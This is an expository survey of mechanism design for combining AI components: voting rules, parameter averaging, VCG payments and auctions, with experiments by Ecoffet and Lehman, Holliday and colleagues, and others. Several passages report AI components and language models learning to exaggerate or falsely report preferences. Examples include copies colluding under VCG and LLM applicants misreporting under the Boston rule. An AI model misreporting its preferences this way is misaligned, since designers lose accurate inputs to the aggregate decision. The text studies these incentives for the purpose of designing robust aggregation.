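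Freezing a component does not undo strategic training. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest training voting policies under many weightings of the moral theories, so that a designer can change the weights later without retraining. Such a policy could learn to vote one way when its theory has a large weight and another way when it has a small one. Freezing the policy would preserve this dependence on the weights.

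A language model might vote strategically without any training on the aggregator. If its prompt describes the voting rule and the other models' likely votes, it could work out that voting for its second choice would prevent its worst outcome. The aggregator cannot easily read the model's values directly, because the model has no separate Q-function. It would have to ask the model what it prefers, and the model might not answer honestly.

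A designer could test whether a model votes strategically by giving it the same options under different rules. Suppose it picks z when its choice alone decides the outcome, but votes for y when told that the other two models will vote for x and y and that ties go to x. If its preferences are the same in both cases, the change in its vote is strategic. Khan and colleagues found that changes in the answer format can shift a model's apparent preferences, so the designer would also need to repeat the test with different wordings.

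### Averaging parameters

Some designers combine networks before they produce any output. If several networks have the same structure, a designer can average their parameters and run the single network that results. This is a game form in which each message is a list of parameters, θᵢ, and the outcome is the policy of the network with parameters

θ̄ = (θ₁ + … + θₖ)/k.

A participant who knows the other messages can produce any network θ\* by submitting kθ\* minus their sum. But no participant is a dictator, because the others could cancel out any message by changing theirs. If the parameters are unbounded and at least three policies are possible, Gibbard's theorem therefore implies that some participant has no dominant message for some set of preferences.

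For the simplest networks, averaging parameters is the same as averaging values. If each Q-value is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and action, averaging the weights also averages the Q-values, so exaggeration works in the same way. With more complex networks, it is hard even to say which message would be honest, because two messages can express the same policy but affect the outcome very differently. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another will multiply it by 6 whether the parameters are 2 and 3 or −2 and −3. Averaging these two networks gives parameters of 0 and 0, so the resulting network always outputs 0.

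Whether a component's output is a freely chosen report depends on who chooses it. If one designer trains several copies of a network separately and averages their parameters at the end, nothing selects a copy's parameters for their effect on the average. If several organizations train copies on their own data and send the parameters to a central server, each organization can alter what it sends. The organizations are then the voters, and they can have conflicting interests even if their networks were all trained on the same kind of task.

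A component can also become a voter if its training signal passes through the average of the components' parameters, θ̄. Let Jᵢ(θ) be the expected reward for component i when the network has parameters θ. Separate training follows the gradient of Jᵢ at the component's own parameters and stops once small changes to them no longer raise Jᵢ. Training through the average follows the gradient at θ̄, so the component's parameters keep changing until small changes to the average no longer raise Jᵢ.

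Suppose three components each set a steering angle with a single parameter, and they prefer 0, 5 and 10 degrees. Each one's reward falls with the square of the distance from its preferred angle. If they train separately, they submit those three angles, and the average is 5. If they then keep training at equal learning rates on the reward from the averaged angle, the first lowers its parameter and the third raises its own by the same amount at every step. With steps of one degree, their parameters after 100 steps are −100, 5 and 110. The average stays at 5, but the first and third parameters never stop moving. If the third component learns twice as fast as the others, the average settles at 6.25 degrees, which is closer to its preferred angle even though its preferences are no stronger.

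## Whether components learn to exaggerate

A component that can choose its own report may still never exaggerate. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that a profitable misreport exists at some profile. As Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit point out in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (2024), we learn little from this about how often a voter has an incentive to misreport or how hard that incentive is to recognize. When components learn their votes, training also may not lead them to the misreport, and several components learning at once may not settle on stable votes.

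In the running example, under action voting with ties going to x, B gains by voting for y instead of z. Suppose this profile occurs once in 10,000 decisions, and B explores on 6% of decisions by picking one of the three votes at random. B will try y at this profile about once in 500,000 decisions. Unless its network generalizes from similar states, B could vote honestly at this profile for a very long time.

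If B does learn to vote for y, the votes are x, y and y, and no component can gain by changing its own. The same is true if all three vote for z, even though A and C rank z last, because z would still have a majority if one vote changed. A will learn to stop voting for z only if another component happens to try a different vote at the same time. The components' final votes therefore depend on where they start and how they explore.

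### Two moral theories with a voting budget

Ecoffet and Lehman tested what voters learn under Nash voting, where each moral theory has a budget of votes for the episode. They used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. The agent moves one cell at a time while the trolley advances. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley takes a side track with fewer people. In the "double" version, the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track.

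The table shows the value each theory assigns to each outcome, where X is the number of people on the main track. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing the man as worse than using the switch.

| Problem | Action | Utilitarian | Deontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Classic | Switch (hits 1 person) | −1 | −1 |
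| Double | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Switch (hits 2 people) | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Push the man | −1 | −4 |

Each theory had its own neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The network received the state of the grid, the value of X, the theory's remaining budget, and the credences, which are the designer's degrees of belief in the two theories. It then voted for or against each of the four possible moves, and each vote reduced the budget by its absolute size. If a theory's votes exceeded its remaining budget, the system scaled them down to fit, which left the theory no budget for the rest of the episode. The two networks trained at the same time for 10 million steps, each on its own theory's values, with X varying from 1 to 10.

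In the classic problem, the theory with the higher credence determined the action, however many people were on the main track. Ecoffet and Lehman explain that each theory has an incentive to spend its whole budget on its preferred action, however small its preference. If nothing is done, the utilitarian theory loses 1 when there are 2 people on the main track and 9 when there are 10, but its best strategy in both cases is to spend its whole budget. They call this flaw stakes insensitivity.

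In the double problem, using the switch is a natural compromise. It avoids the worst outcome under the deontological theory and, when X is large, comes close to the best outcome under the utilitarian theory. But apart from minor artifacts, the trained system never used the switch. It pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had the higher credence.

A simplified version with one decision per episode shows why. Suppose there are two theories, each with a budget of 1, and the first has credence w, greater than one half. If the first theory puts its whole budget on its favourite action, that action leads every other by w. The second theory can reduce the lead over any rival by at most 1 − w, whether it votes against the favourite or for the rival. Since 1 − w is less than w, the favourite always wins. The first theory is therefore a dictator in Gibbard's terms, and it can get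 its favourite action without compromising.

With only two theories, one of them always has this power unless their credences are equal. With three theories, none with a credence above one half, no theory could force its favourite against the other two. Gibbard's theorem would then apply to any decision with at least three actions, and a theory's best vote could depend on the other votes. Ecoffet and Lehman did not test this case. Their results show that learners discover the value of voting with full force, but not whether they learn to support a second choice, as B does in the running example.

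### What restrains the votes

The theories exaggerated less when they could save some of their budgets for a later vote. Ecoffet and Lehman ran a version in which each episode contained two classic trolley problems, with a new X for the second but no new budget. When few people were at risk in the first problem, the utilitarian theory saved some of its budget for the second, where the stakes were likely to be higher. The number of people at risk therefore had some influence on the first decision.

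Ecoffet and Lehman also tested whether the networks would compromise without information about their opponents' theories. During training on the double problem, each network was randomly assigned the utilitarian theory, the deontological theory or an altered deontological theory that rated the switch at −4 and pushing at −1. Each network received its own theory as input but not its opponent's. When a utilitarian network was later paired with a deontological one, the system sometimes used the switch. They conclude that the earlier lack of compromise was partly due to tactical voting against a known opponent.

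However, in a single decision, the theory with the higher credence could force its favourite whatever the other theory did. So either the uncertainty affected how the theories spread their budgets over the several moves in an episode, or the compromises came from incomplete training. The plots for this experiment also show some instability.

Making large votes use up more of the budget could have a similar effect. When each vote used up its square instead of its absolute size, the system used the switch in some cases where the credences were nearly equal. Ecoffet and Lehman attribute this mainly to unstable training, but it may be partly a real effect. In a single decision with three actions and a budget of 1, a theory can support its favourite and oppose both rivals, which gives the favourite a lead of at most √1.5, or 1.22, over each rival before the votes are weighted by credence. To block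 that favourite, the other theory only has to put one rival ahead of it, and it can shift that comparison by √2, or 1.41. When the credences are between about 46% and 54%, neither theory can guarantee that its favourite wins.

Budgets could also create new kinds of strategic behaviour. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest, but did not investigate, that a theory might steer the agent into situations where another theory has a lot at stake, to make that other theory use up its budget.

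### Votes computed from values

Variance voting computes the votes by rescaling each theory's on-policy Q-values, so a network learns only to estimate those values accurately. In the double problem, this system used the switch whenever the credences were fairly close, and more readily as X increased.

It was also sensitive to the stakes in the classic problem, because it divides a theory's values by a measure of their spread averaged over many episodes. A theory's votes therefore remain larger in episodes where the stakes are higher for that theory. If the system rescaled each decision separately, a theory choosing between two actions would always cast votes of the same size, and the system would again be insensitive to the stakes.

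The table shows the credence in utilitarianism above which the system uses the switch, calculated for a simplified problem with one decision per episode and X spread evenly between 1 and 10. The last two rows include a "doomsday" action, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological theory.

| Rule | X = 2 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash voting | 50% | 50% |
| Variance voting | 84% | 37% |
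| Nash voting with doomsday | 50% | 50% |
| Variance voting with doomsday | 97% | 78% |

Both theories rank doomsday last, so neither system chooses it. But under variance voting, adding it as an option multiplies the spread of the utilitarian theory's values by about 54 and that of the deontological theory's by only 9, so the utilitarian theory's preference for the switch counts for much less. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in the full grid world, where adding doomsday often changed the outcome from using the switch to doing nothing. Their Nash voters were unaffected because they had no reason to use votes against an action that nobody supported.

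Removing an action that every theory ranks below another would solve the problem in this example. But if a third theory with a tiny credence favoured doomsday, the action would have to stay and would still affect the other votes. The result also depends on which episodes are used to measure the spread. In the simplified problem without doomsday, if X ranged up to 100 instead of 10, the credence needed to use the switch at X = 10 would rise from 37% to 86%.

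Computed votes can also be too strong by mistake. In another version, a guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push him. The deontological theory treats lying as a minor wrong and pushing as a serious one. When the system computed votes from ordinary Q-learning values, the agent often lied and then did not push the man, which is worse than doing nothing under the deontological theory and no better under the utilitarian one. This happened because Q-learning calculates each theory's values as if that theory will control the later steps. On-policy values corrected the error, and theories trained by Nash voting largely avoided it because their votes were trained on what actually followed them.

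### Training that does not settle

Nash voting often failed to reach a stable result. Ecoffet and Lehman plotted the system's choices every 500,000 steps, and in several experiments the choices kept changing. When an episode contained two double trolley problems, training was completely unstable, and they could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed. Variance voting was unstable only in the experiment with the guard, where it oscillated around an equilibrium.

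The experiments provide limited evidence because the researchers trained each variant only once and, for the unstable runs, picked by eye the plot that seemed closest to an equilibrium. The lack of compromise in the double problem is fairly convincing because the simplified calculation predicts it. The occasional compromises with an unknown opponent are weaker evidence because they come from one of the unstable runs.

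Variance voting can also fail to settle on an action, even though its voters can't choose their votes. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a task in which two theories with equal credence disagree about the first action. Each assigns 100 to its preferred action and 0 to the other. Whichever action the system takes, it reaches a state where the theory that preferred that action has more varied values than the other. In one case, the average variances are 1,300 for that theory and 1,252 for the other. Dividing by the larger spread weakens that theory's votes, so the system switches to the other action. The other theory's votes are then weakened in the same way, and the system switches back. Choosing each action half the time would be stable, but the algorithm always picks a single action.

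### Networks trained to manipulate voting rules

Holliday and colleagues tested how easily a neural network can learn to manipulate. They trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes against eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network represented one voter, and all the others voted honestly. It received its own utilities for the candidates and one of six kinds of information about the election:

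- the number of first-place votes for each candidate;
- the order of the candidates by first-place votes;
- the winner of each head-to-head comparison;
- the margin in each comparison;
- the order of those margins by size;
- the candidates who would win if everyone voted honestly.

The network then chose a ranking to submit, from up to 720 possible rankings when there were six candidates. The researchers had calculated which rankings were best for the voter in each training election and trained the networks to pick one of them. They measured success as the voter's gain over submitting an honest ranking, divided by the difference in value to the voter between the best and worst candidates. For comparison, they calculated the gain of an ideal manipulator who knew every vote.

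The Borda count was especially easy to manipulate, and smaller networks could learn to do it. Instant runoff, which is single transferable vote with one winner, was much more resistant. An ideal manipulator gains more under instant runoff than under some other rules, but networks with limited information could capture only part of that gain. The most resistant rules overall were Minimax and Split Cycle, both based on head-to-head comparisons. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Split Cycle discards the narrowest victory in every cycle of victories and picks a candidate who is then undefeated.

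The networks' gains from voting dishonestly depended heavily on the information they were given. Given only the winner of each head-to-head comparison, large enough networks learned to gain under all eight rules in two of the three kinds of simulated election. With six candidates, the number of first-place votes was of little use except under action voting. Under instant runoff, a network given only the winner of an honest election achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, the same information was almost useless, and some networks did worse than if they had voted honestly.

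Networks gained most when all utilities were random and independent, and less when the voters' rankings were scattered around a common ranking, which is closer to an ensemble whose components share a reward. When voters and candidates were random points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks could not learn to gain under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores. In the other two kinds of election, networks did learn to manipulate Nanson's rule, although finding a successful manipulation is computationally hard in the worst case when the number of candidates can grow.

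It is uncertain how far these findings carry over to an ensemble. The networks' training data showed which false rankings would work, whereas a component trained by reinforcement learning would have to discover them from its rewards. But a component may have better information than these networks had. If the other components have frozen, deterministic policies and see the same state, the state determines their votes, so a component could learn which vote works best in each state without seeing the others' votes.

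Holliday and colleagues leave open what would happen if every voter manipulated. Their networks never faced one another, and Ecoffet and Lehman trained only two voters together, so neither study tests an ensemble of three or more components that learn their votes jointly from different rewards. A test would need to compare the learned votes with the components' values, check whether each false vote benefits the component that casts it, and repeat the training enough times to distinguish stable strategies from chance results.

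### Language models that report to a known rule

Language models sometimes misreport without being trained to. Whether this helps them depends on the rule. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave five simulated applicants preferences over five places, such as jobs or schools. Each applicant was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt explained the matching rule and listed everyone's preferences, and each applicant submitted a ranking that did not have to be truthful.

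Matching differs from voting because each applicant cares only about its own place. This rules out most rankings of complete outcomes, so some matching rules can be strategy-proof without a dictator. The study compared five rules:

| Rule | How it works | Strategy-proof for applicants? | Truthful rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Places hold their best applicant provisionally and can replace it | Yes | Usually close to 100% |
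| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in a random order | Yes | 99–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Applicants trade their priorities | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Repeats deferred acceptance without claims that block others but don't help the claimant | No | Slightly lower than under deferred acceptance |
| Boston | Every acceptance is final | No | By far the lowest |

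Under the Boston rule, an applicant that misses its first choice may find its second choice already taken, so it can sometimes do better by ranking a less popular place first. The models often misreported under this rule, and those that did tended to get better places than they would have if everyone had been truthful. This comparison does not isolate the effect of each misreport, because the other applicants were also changing their reports.

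Misreporting was less successful under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. In two markets where an applicant could gain by lying, 87% of rankings were truthful on average, compared with 95% under ordinary deferred acceptance. The false rankings often left the models worse off. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the models had misunderstood the rule or reasoned too much about the other applicants. The models also misreported under top trading cycles, where lying can never help. Truthful reports were less common when the prompt described a job market than when it described school admissions.

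False reports can therefore come from confusion instead of strategy. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding the item's true value is always optimal, because a lower bid does not reduce the price and may lose the item. Yet all four models bid too low, by an average of $0.50 to $5.30 for items worth up to $49. Their most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to leave a profit, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid.

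Under deferred acceptance, the same models put an average of 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. A short explanation that a rejection does not harm an applicant's later chances reduced this to 0.2%. In the auctions, asking the models to think about their opponents increased the average error by $0.76. Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made mistakes, and note that more capable models already bid close to their true values. Better reasoning may therefore lead models to misreport less under strategy-proof rules but help them misreport more effectively under other rules.

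There is less evidence on voting itself. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark for strategic voting in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, but they have not reported results for any language model, and they found no peer-reviewed study that measured how often models find false votes that benefit them in this setting. Their benchmark contains 600 elections with five voters each. In exactly half of them, a model can get a better outcome by voting falsely. The model receives its assigned preferences, the other votes, the voting rule and the tie-break. A program then checks every possible vote to see whether the model's choice improved on an honest vote and whether a better choice existed.

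The benchmark also varies the instructions, with some prompts asking for an honest vote and others telling the model to get the best result it can. A model that lies only when told to win may vote honestly in an ensemble that runs under ordinary instructions. A model that also submits false votes in the elections where lying cannot help is probably not acting strategically.

In the benchmark elections where a voter could profit by lying, a randomly chosen vote is profitable 22% of the time. The rate is 30% under instant runoff and 13% under the Borda count, although Holliday and colleagues found Borda much easier for networks to learn to manipulate. A model that succeeded 25% of the time under both rules would therefore be doing better than chance under Borda and worse than chance under instant runoff.

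## Internal payments between components

A designer can charge components for influence by subtracting a payment from their reward. If the ensemble takes action a and component i pays p, the component's net reward is Uᵢ(a) − p. Economists call preferences of this form quasilinear.

With payments, an option is an action together with what each component pays. Components can't rank these options in every possible order, because each prefers to pay less for the same action and is indifferent to what the others pay. For example, if component A values action x at 10 and action y at 6, it must prefer x at a price of 3 to y for free, but y for free to x at a price of 5. Like single-peakedness, this restriction excludes preference profiles that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem requires, so strategy-proof rules without a dictator become possible.

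### Second-price auctions and their general form

In a second-price (Vickrey) auction, the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. Garrido-Merchán works through a case where the highest rival bid is 7. A bidder that values the item at 10 gains 3 by bidding 10. Bidding 12 makes no difference, and bidding 5 loses the item. A bidder that values the item at 5 gains nothing by bidding honestly, but bidding 8 would win it for 7, a loss of 2. The highest rival bid sets the price, and a bidder's own bid decides only whether it buys at that price. An honest bid wins the item if it is worth more than that price and loses it if it is worth less, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

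The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG) extends this to choices that affect everyone. Each component reports a value vᵢ(a) for every action, and the aggregator picks the action a\* with the highest total. Component i then pays

pᵢ = [max over a of Σ vⱼ(a)] − Σ vⱼ(a\*),

where both sums leave out i. The first term is the most the others could get if i were absent, and the second is what they get now. Each component therefore pays for the loss it causes the others.

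Honest reporting is a dominant strategy because component i's payoff, its value minus its payment, equals Uᵢ(a\*) + Σ vⱼ(a\*) minus a term that i's report cannot affect. This payoff is highest when a\* maximizes the sum of i's true value and the others' reported values. If i reports honestly, the aggregator maximizes that sum, whatever the others report.

In the running example, y wins with a total of 23. It would also win if any one component were absent, so no component pays. If C's values were 9, 10 and 0 instead, x would win without B, and B would have to pay 3.

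| C's values (x, y, z) | Component | Best total for the others without it | Others' total at y | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 10, 0 | A | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| 4, 10, 0 | B | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 4, 10, 0 | C | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 9, 10, 0 | A | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| 9, 10, 0 | B | 19 | 16 | 3 |
| 9, 10, 0 | C | 13 | 13 | 0 |

A can still make x win in the original example by reporting 20 for it. But the others would then get 4 instead of 17, so A would pay 13 and end up with −3 instead of the 6 it would get by reporting honestly.

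After payments, each component ends up with the total value when it is present minus the best total value without it. For B in the second case, that is 23 − 19 = 4. Garrido-Merchán points out that cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning uses the same formula, called the "difference reward", to make training less noisy.

VCG does not prevent components from gaining by misreporting together. Suppose the original ensemble includes an exact copy of A. The honest totals are 24 for x and 29 for y, so y wins. If A and its copy both report 100 for x, x wins. It would still win if either of them were absent, so neither pays anything, and each gets 10 instead of 6. Two copies that share parameters always change their reports together, so training could easily find this joint misreport.

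Payments also don't fix the scale of the rewards. If A's designer multiplies its rewards by 10, x wins, as it does without payments, and A pays only 13. A person who bids more has less money for other things, but a component's payment is only subtracted from its reward, so how much it matters depends on the scale the designer chose.

### Roberts' theorem

VCG maximizes the sum of the components' values, and a theorem by Kevin Roberts shows that payments make few other rules possible. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, call it the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for quasilinear preferences. It assumes that there are at least three options, that a component's values can be any real numbers, and that every option wins at some profile. If some system of payments makes a deterministic rule strategy-proof, the rule must pick the action that maximizes

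Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ(a) − κ(a).

The weights λᵢ are fixed and nonnegative, with at least one positive, and κ(a) is a fixed handicap for action a. Rules of this form are affine maximizers, which the lecture notes *Mechanisms with Payments* describe as simple variations of VCG. A designer could give a safety component twice the weight of the others, or give an irreversible action a large handicap. A dictatorship is the case where only one component has a positive weight.

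No payments can make action voting strategy-proof. Suppose, for example, that A votes for x, C votes for y, and ties go to x. B gets y by voting for it and x otherwise. Votes for x and z must cost B the same, because both produce x and B would otherwise choose the cheaper one whatever its preferences. If B values x, y and z at 0, 7 and 10, it votes honestly for z only if a vote for y costs at least 7 more than a vote for x. But if its values are 6, 7 and 0, it votes honestly for y only if that vote costs at most 1 more. No price for a y vote meets both conditions.

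The theorem can fail when values are bounded, as rewards usually are. Mishra and Sen give an example with two voters, three options and values between 0 and 1. The rule usually picks the option with the highest total value, after subtracting 1.5 from the first option's total. But it always picks the third option if voter 1 values it at least 0.5 more than the second and voter 2 values it at least 0.5 less. Suitable payments make this rule strategy-proof, although it isn't an affine maximizer. Mishra and Sen also prove that if a rule treats all options alike and payments can make it strategy-proof, it must maximize a weighted sum of the voters' values, even when each voter's values lie in a bounded open interval.

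Payments can also work when a voter's utility is not value minus payment. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, identify the largest class of such preferences that allows rules with VCG's main properties. In their version of Roberts' theorem, the rule maximizes a weighted sum of what the voters are willing to pay.

### Auctions for the right to act

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, used payments to build a policy out of separate learners. Each component can carry out one action and learns how much to bid for the right to do so in each state. The highest bidder acts, then in effect sells the resulting state to the winner of the next auction. Its utility is

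r + γ × (highest bid at the next state) − (second-highest bid at the current state),

where r is the reward from the environment. Components that lose the auction get nothing.

Suppose a robot in a corridor earns 1 for reaching the goal, and γ is 0.9. In the cell next to the goal, the component that moves forward can earn 1, so it bids 1. One cell further back, moving forward earns no reward but produces a state that sells for 1, so an honest bid is 0.9. These bids are the optimal Q-values, and the component with the best action always bids highest. Chang and colleagues prove that every component bidding its optimal Q-value is a Nash equilibrium.

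The system includes at least two copies of each component to keep payments balanced. The seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, so a buyer can raise its bid without paying more. This inflates the value of earlier states, an effect called a market bubble. If two copies have the same values and bid honestly, the two highest bids are equal, so the buyer pays what the seller receives.

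Copies also discourage overbidding. Suppose two components value an item at 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0. The first wins for free, and the second could win only by paying 100, so these bids are a Nash equilibrium in which the component that values the item less wins. If the first has a copy with the same bidding policy, the winner has to pay 100 for something worth 1, and training will lower the bid. This depends on the copies bidding alike, because if they chose their bids separately, bids of 100 from one component and 0 from all the others would still be an equilibrium. In practice, Chang and colleagues found little difference in overall performance between copies with shared and separate bidding policies.

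Their bidding policies are random, so even identical copies rarely submit identical bids. They therefore compared three versions of the payments.

| Version | Seller receives | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | Highest bid | Second-highest bid |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid |
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid |

In a one-step task with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, components with copies and second-price payments learned bids closer to the true values than single components did with first-price, second-price or no payments. In a longer task, the robot had to move right along a chain of states to earn 0.8. Without copies, bids in the two credit-conserving versions fell almost to zero. In the Vickrey version, the component that moved left outbid the one that moved right, with or without copies. The credit-conserving version with copies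 learned fastest, and its bids were closest to the optimal Q-values.

Honest bidding does not guarantee a good policy. The appendix to *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* describes a task where a robot can stay in one state for a reward of 0.3 per step or alternate between two states for 0.5 per step. In the credit-conserving version without copies, moving to the other state earns 0.5, but that state sells for nothing because only one component values it. Staying earns 0.3 plus a resale price of about 0.5. The component that stays therefore wins every auction, even though both components bid honestly. Adding copies raised the resale price of the other state and led to a better policy.

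The method also worked with larger components. With three frozen policies for moving between rooms, the bidders adapted faster to a new goal than a single network that chose among the same policies. Results from these experiments were averaged over only three to five training runs. The experiments show that auctions can coordinate components, but because the environment had a single reward function, they don't show that auctions can settle conflicts between components with different goals.

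### Honesty over many steps

Chang and colleagues' auction is strategy-proof at a single step if the value of winning is fixed in advance. Over several steps, that value depends on later bids. If later components bid too much or too little, the optimal Q-value is no longer the best bid, so bidding it is only a Nash equilibrium. In tasks with a fixed number of steps, it is also the only equilibrium left after repeatedly removing bids that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

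Even this result assumes that components treat each auction separately. If one component wins two auctions in a row in the Vickrey version, it is both the seller and the buyer in the second. It receives its own bid but pays only the second-highest bid, so it can increase its total reward without limit by bidding higher. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) therefore state in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that honest bidding requires bidders who care only about the immediate transaction.

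Applying VCG separately at each step makes a component's on-policy values include the payments it expects to make later, so the aggregator maximizes reward minus future payments. It may avoid states with high total reward because the components would have to pay a lot there.

A designer can restore strategy-proofness by holding one auction for the whole run. In *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025), each bidder reports a complete reward function, and the mechanism chooses a policy and the prices. When the environment is known, a bidder maximizes its average utility by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. The options are whole policies, and the aggregator has to do the planning itself.

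### Components with different goals

An auction for control suits components whose payoffs depend only on what they earn by acting. When components have different reward functions, the losers' payoffs also depend on which component wins. In the running example, control is worth 10 to A if B would otherwise choose z, but only 4 if C would otherwise choose y. A's honest bid therefore depends on which component would win in its place.

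Shabadi and Mallik (2026) trained components of this kind in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*. In one task, a robot had to feed cats before they wandered off, and each cat had its own component. The highest bidder controlled the robot for several steps, and training subtracted a fixed fraction of its bid from its reward. In another version, training also penalized the losing components for their bids.

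They define a component's control gain as its value from winning minus the lowest value it could get from losing. They prove that when only the winner pays and one component's gain is sufficiently larger than the others', that component wins in every Nash equilibrium without random bids. When every component pays, the equilibrium bids are random. If the two largest gains are 10 and 6, the component with a gain of 10 wins 70% of the time. Neither version is strategy-proof, because the winner pays its own bid and does best to bid only just enough to win.

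The auction also does not account for how many components benefit from an action. In the running example, every component has a control gain of 10, since each could get its favourite or its worst action, so the auction cannot distinguish between them, even though action y has by far the highest total value. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that one urgent goal can override several less urgent ones whose combined value is higher.

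The robot's score was the number of cats fed minus the number missed. It averaged 49 when only the winner paid and 73 when everyone did. A single policy and a version of W-learning with neural networks both scored below zero. When Shabadi and Mallik removed the payments, all the components bid too much and performance fell. Very large payments discouraged them from bidding at all.

### Competition and learning

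Gemp and colleagues adapted the auctions of Chang and colleagues to language models. They argue that independent owners would not supply the copies, because a winner that pays the full value of what it buys makes no profit. Without copies, a state has only one buyer, which can bid almost nothing. Earlier components then cannot cover their costs, and the market collapses. In the Vickrey version, the platform has to make up the difference, which came to $0.88 in one sale for a task worth $1. Inside a single system, the designer can create this reward at no cost, although it can still cause bubbles.

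They therefore relied on competition between similar but not identical agents, mostly in first-price auctions, where an agent that bids its true value makes no profit. Garrido-Merchán gives the standard equilibrium for two bidders, in which each bids half its value. The agents of Gemp and colleagues also learned to bid below their values. The researchers required honest bids in their second-price auctions, so those experiments do not test whether agents would learn to bid honestly.

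The results depended heavily on how the agents learned to bid. In a task where agents gathered documents and answered questions, they succeeded 73% of the time with one learning method and only 40% with another, under the same auction rules. The weaker method compared each profit with an average of past profits. As competition reduced profits, even a winning higher bid looked like a failure because its profit fell below that average, so the agents kept bidding too little.

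### Whether payments affect the components

Payments discourage a component from exaggerating only if training subtracts them from its reward. If the system records the payment of 13 that A owes under VCG for making x win, but trains A only on its value for the action, training still reinforces the exaggeration.

Adding payments to an ensemble of frozen components does not change their outputs. A component that learned to exaggerate before the designer froze it will keep exaggerating, however much it is charged. Gemp and colleagues kept their language models frozen but gave each one a small bidding network that continued to learn from its profits.

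Payments can also affect frozen components by determining which ones remain. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), language-model agents bid for control, and profits pass back to agents that acted earlier. According to Gemp and colleagues, agents that run out of money drop out, but agents do not adjust their behaviour to earn more. Such a system can remove an agent that bids too much even if that agent never learns to bid less.

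A language model can also respond to a payment described in its prompt, but its behaviour depends on whether it understands the rule and tries to maximize the stated profit. The low bids that Zhu and colleagues observed are one example. People have also departed from honest bidding in second-price auctions, though they do better when the price rises openly and each bidder only has to decide when to stop.
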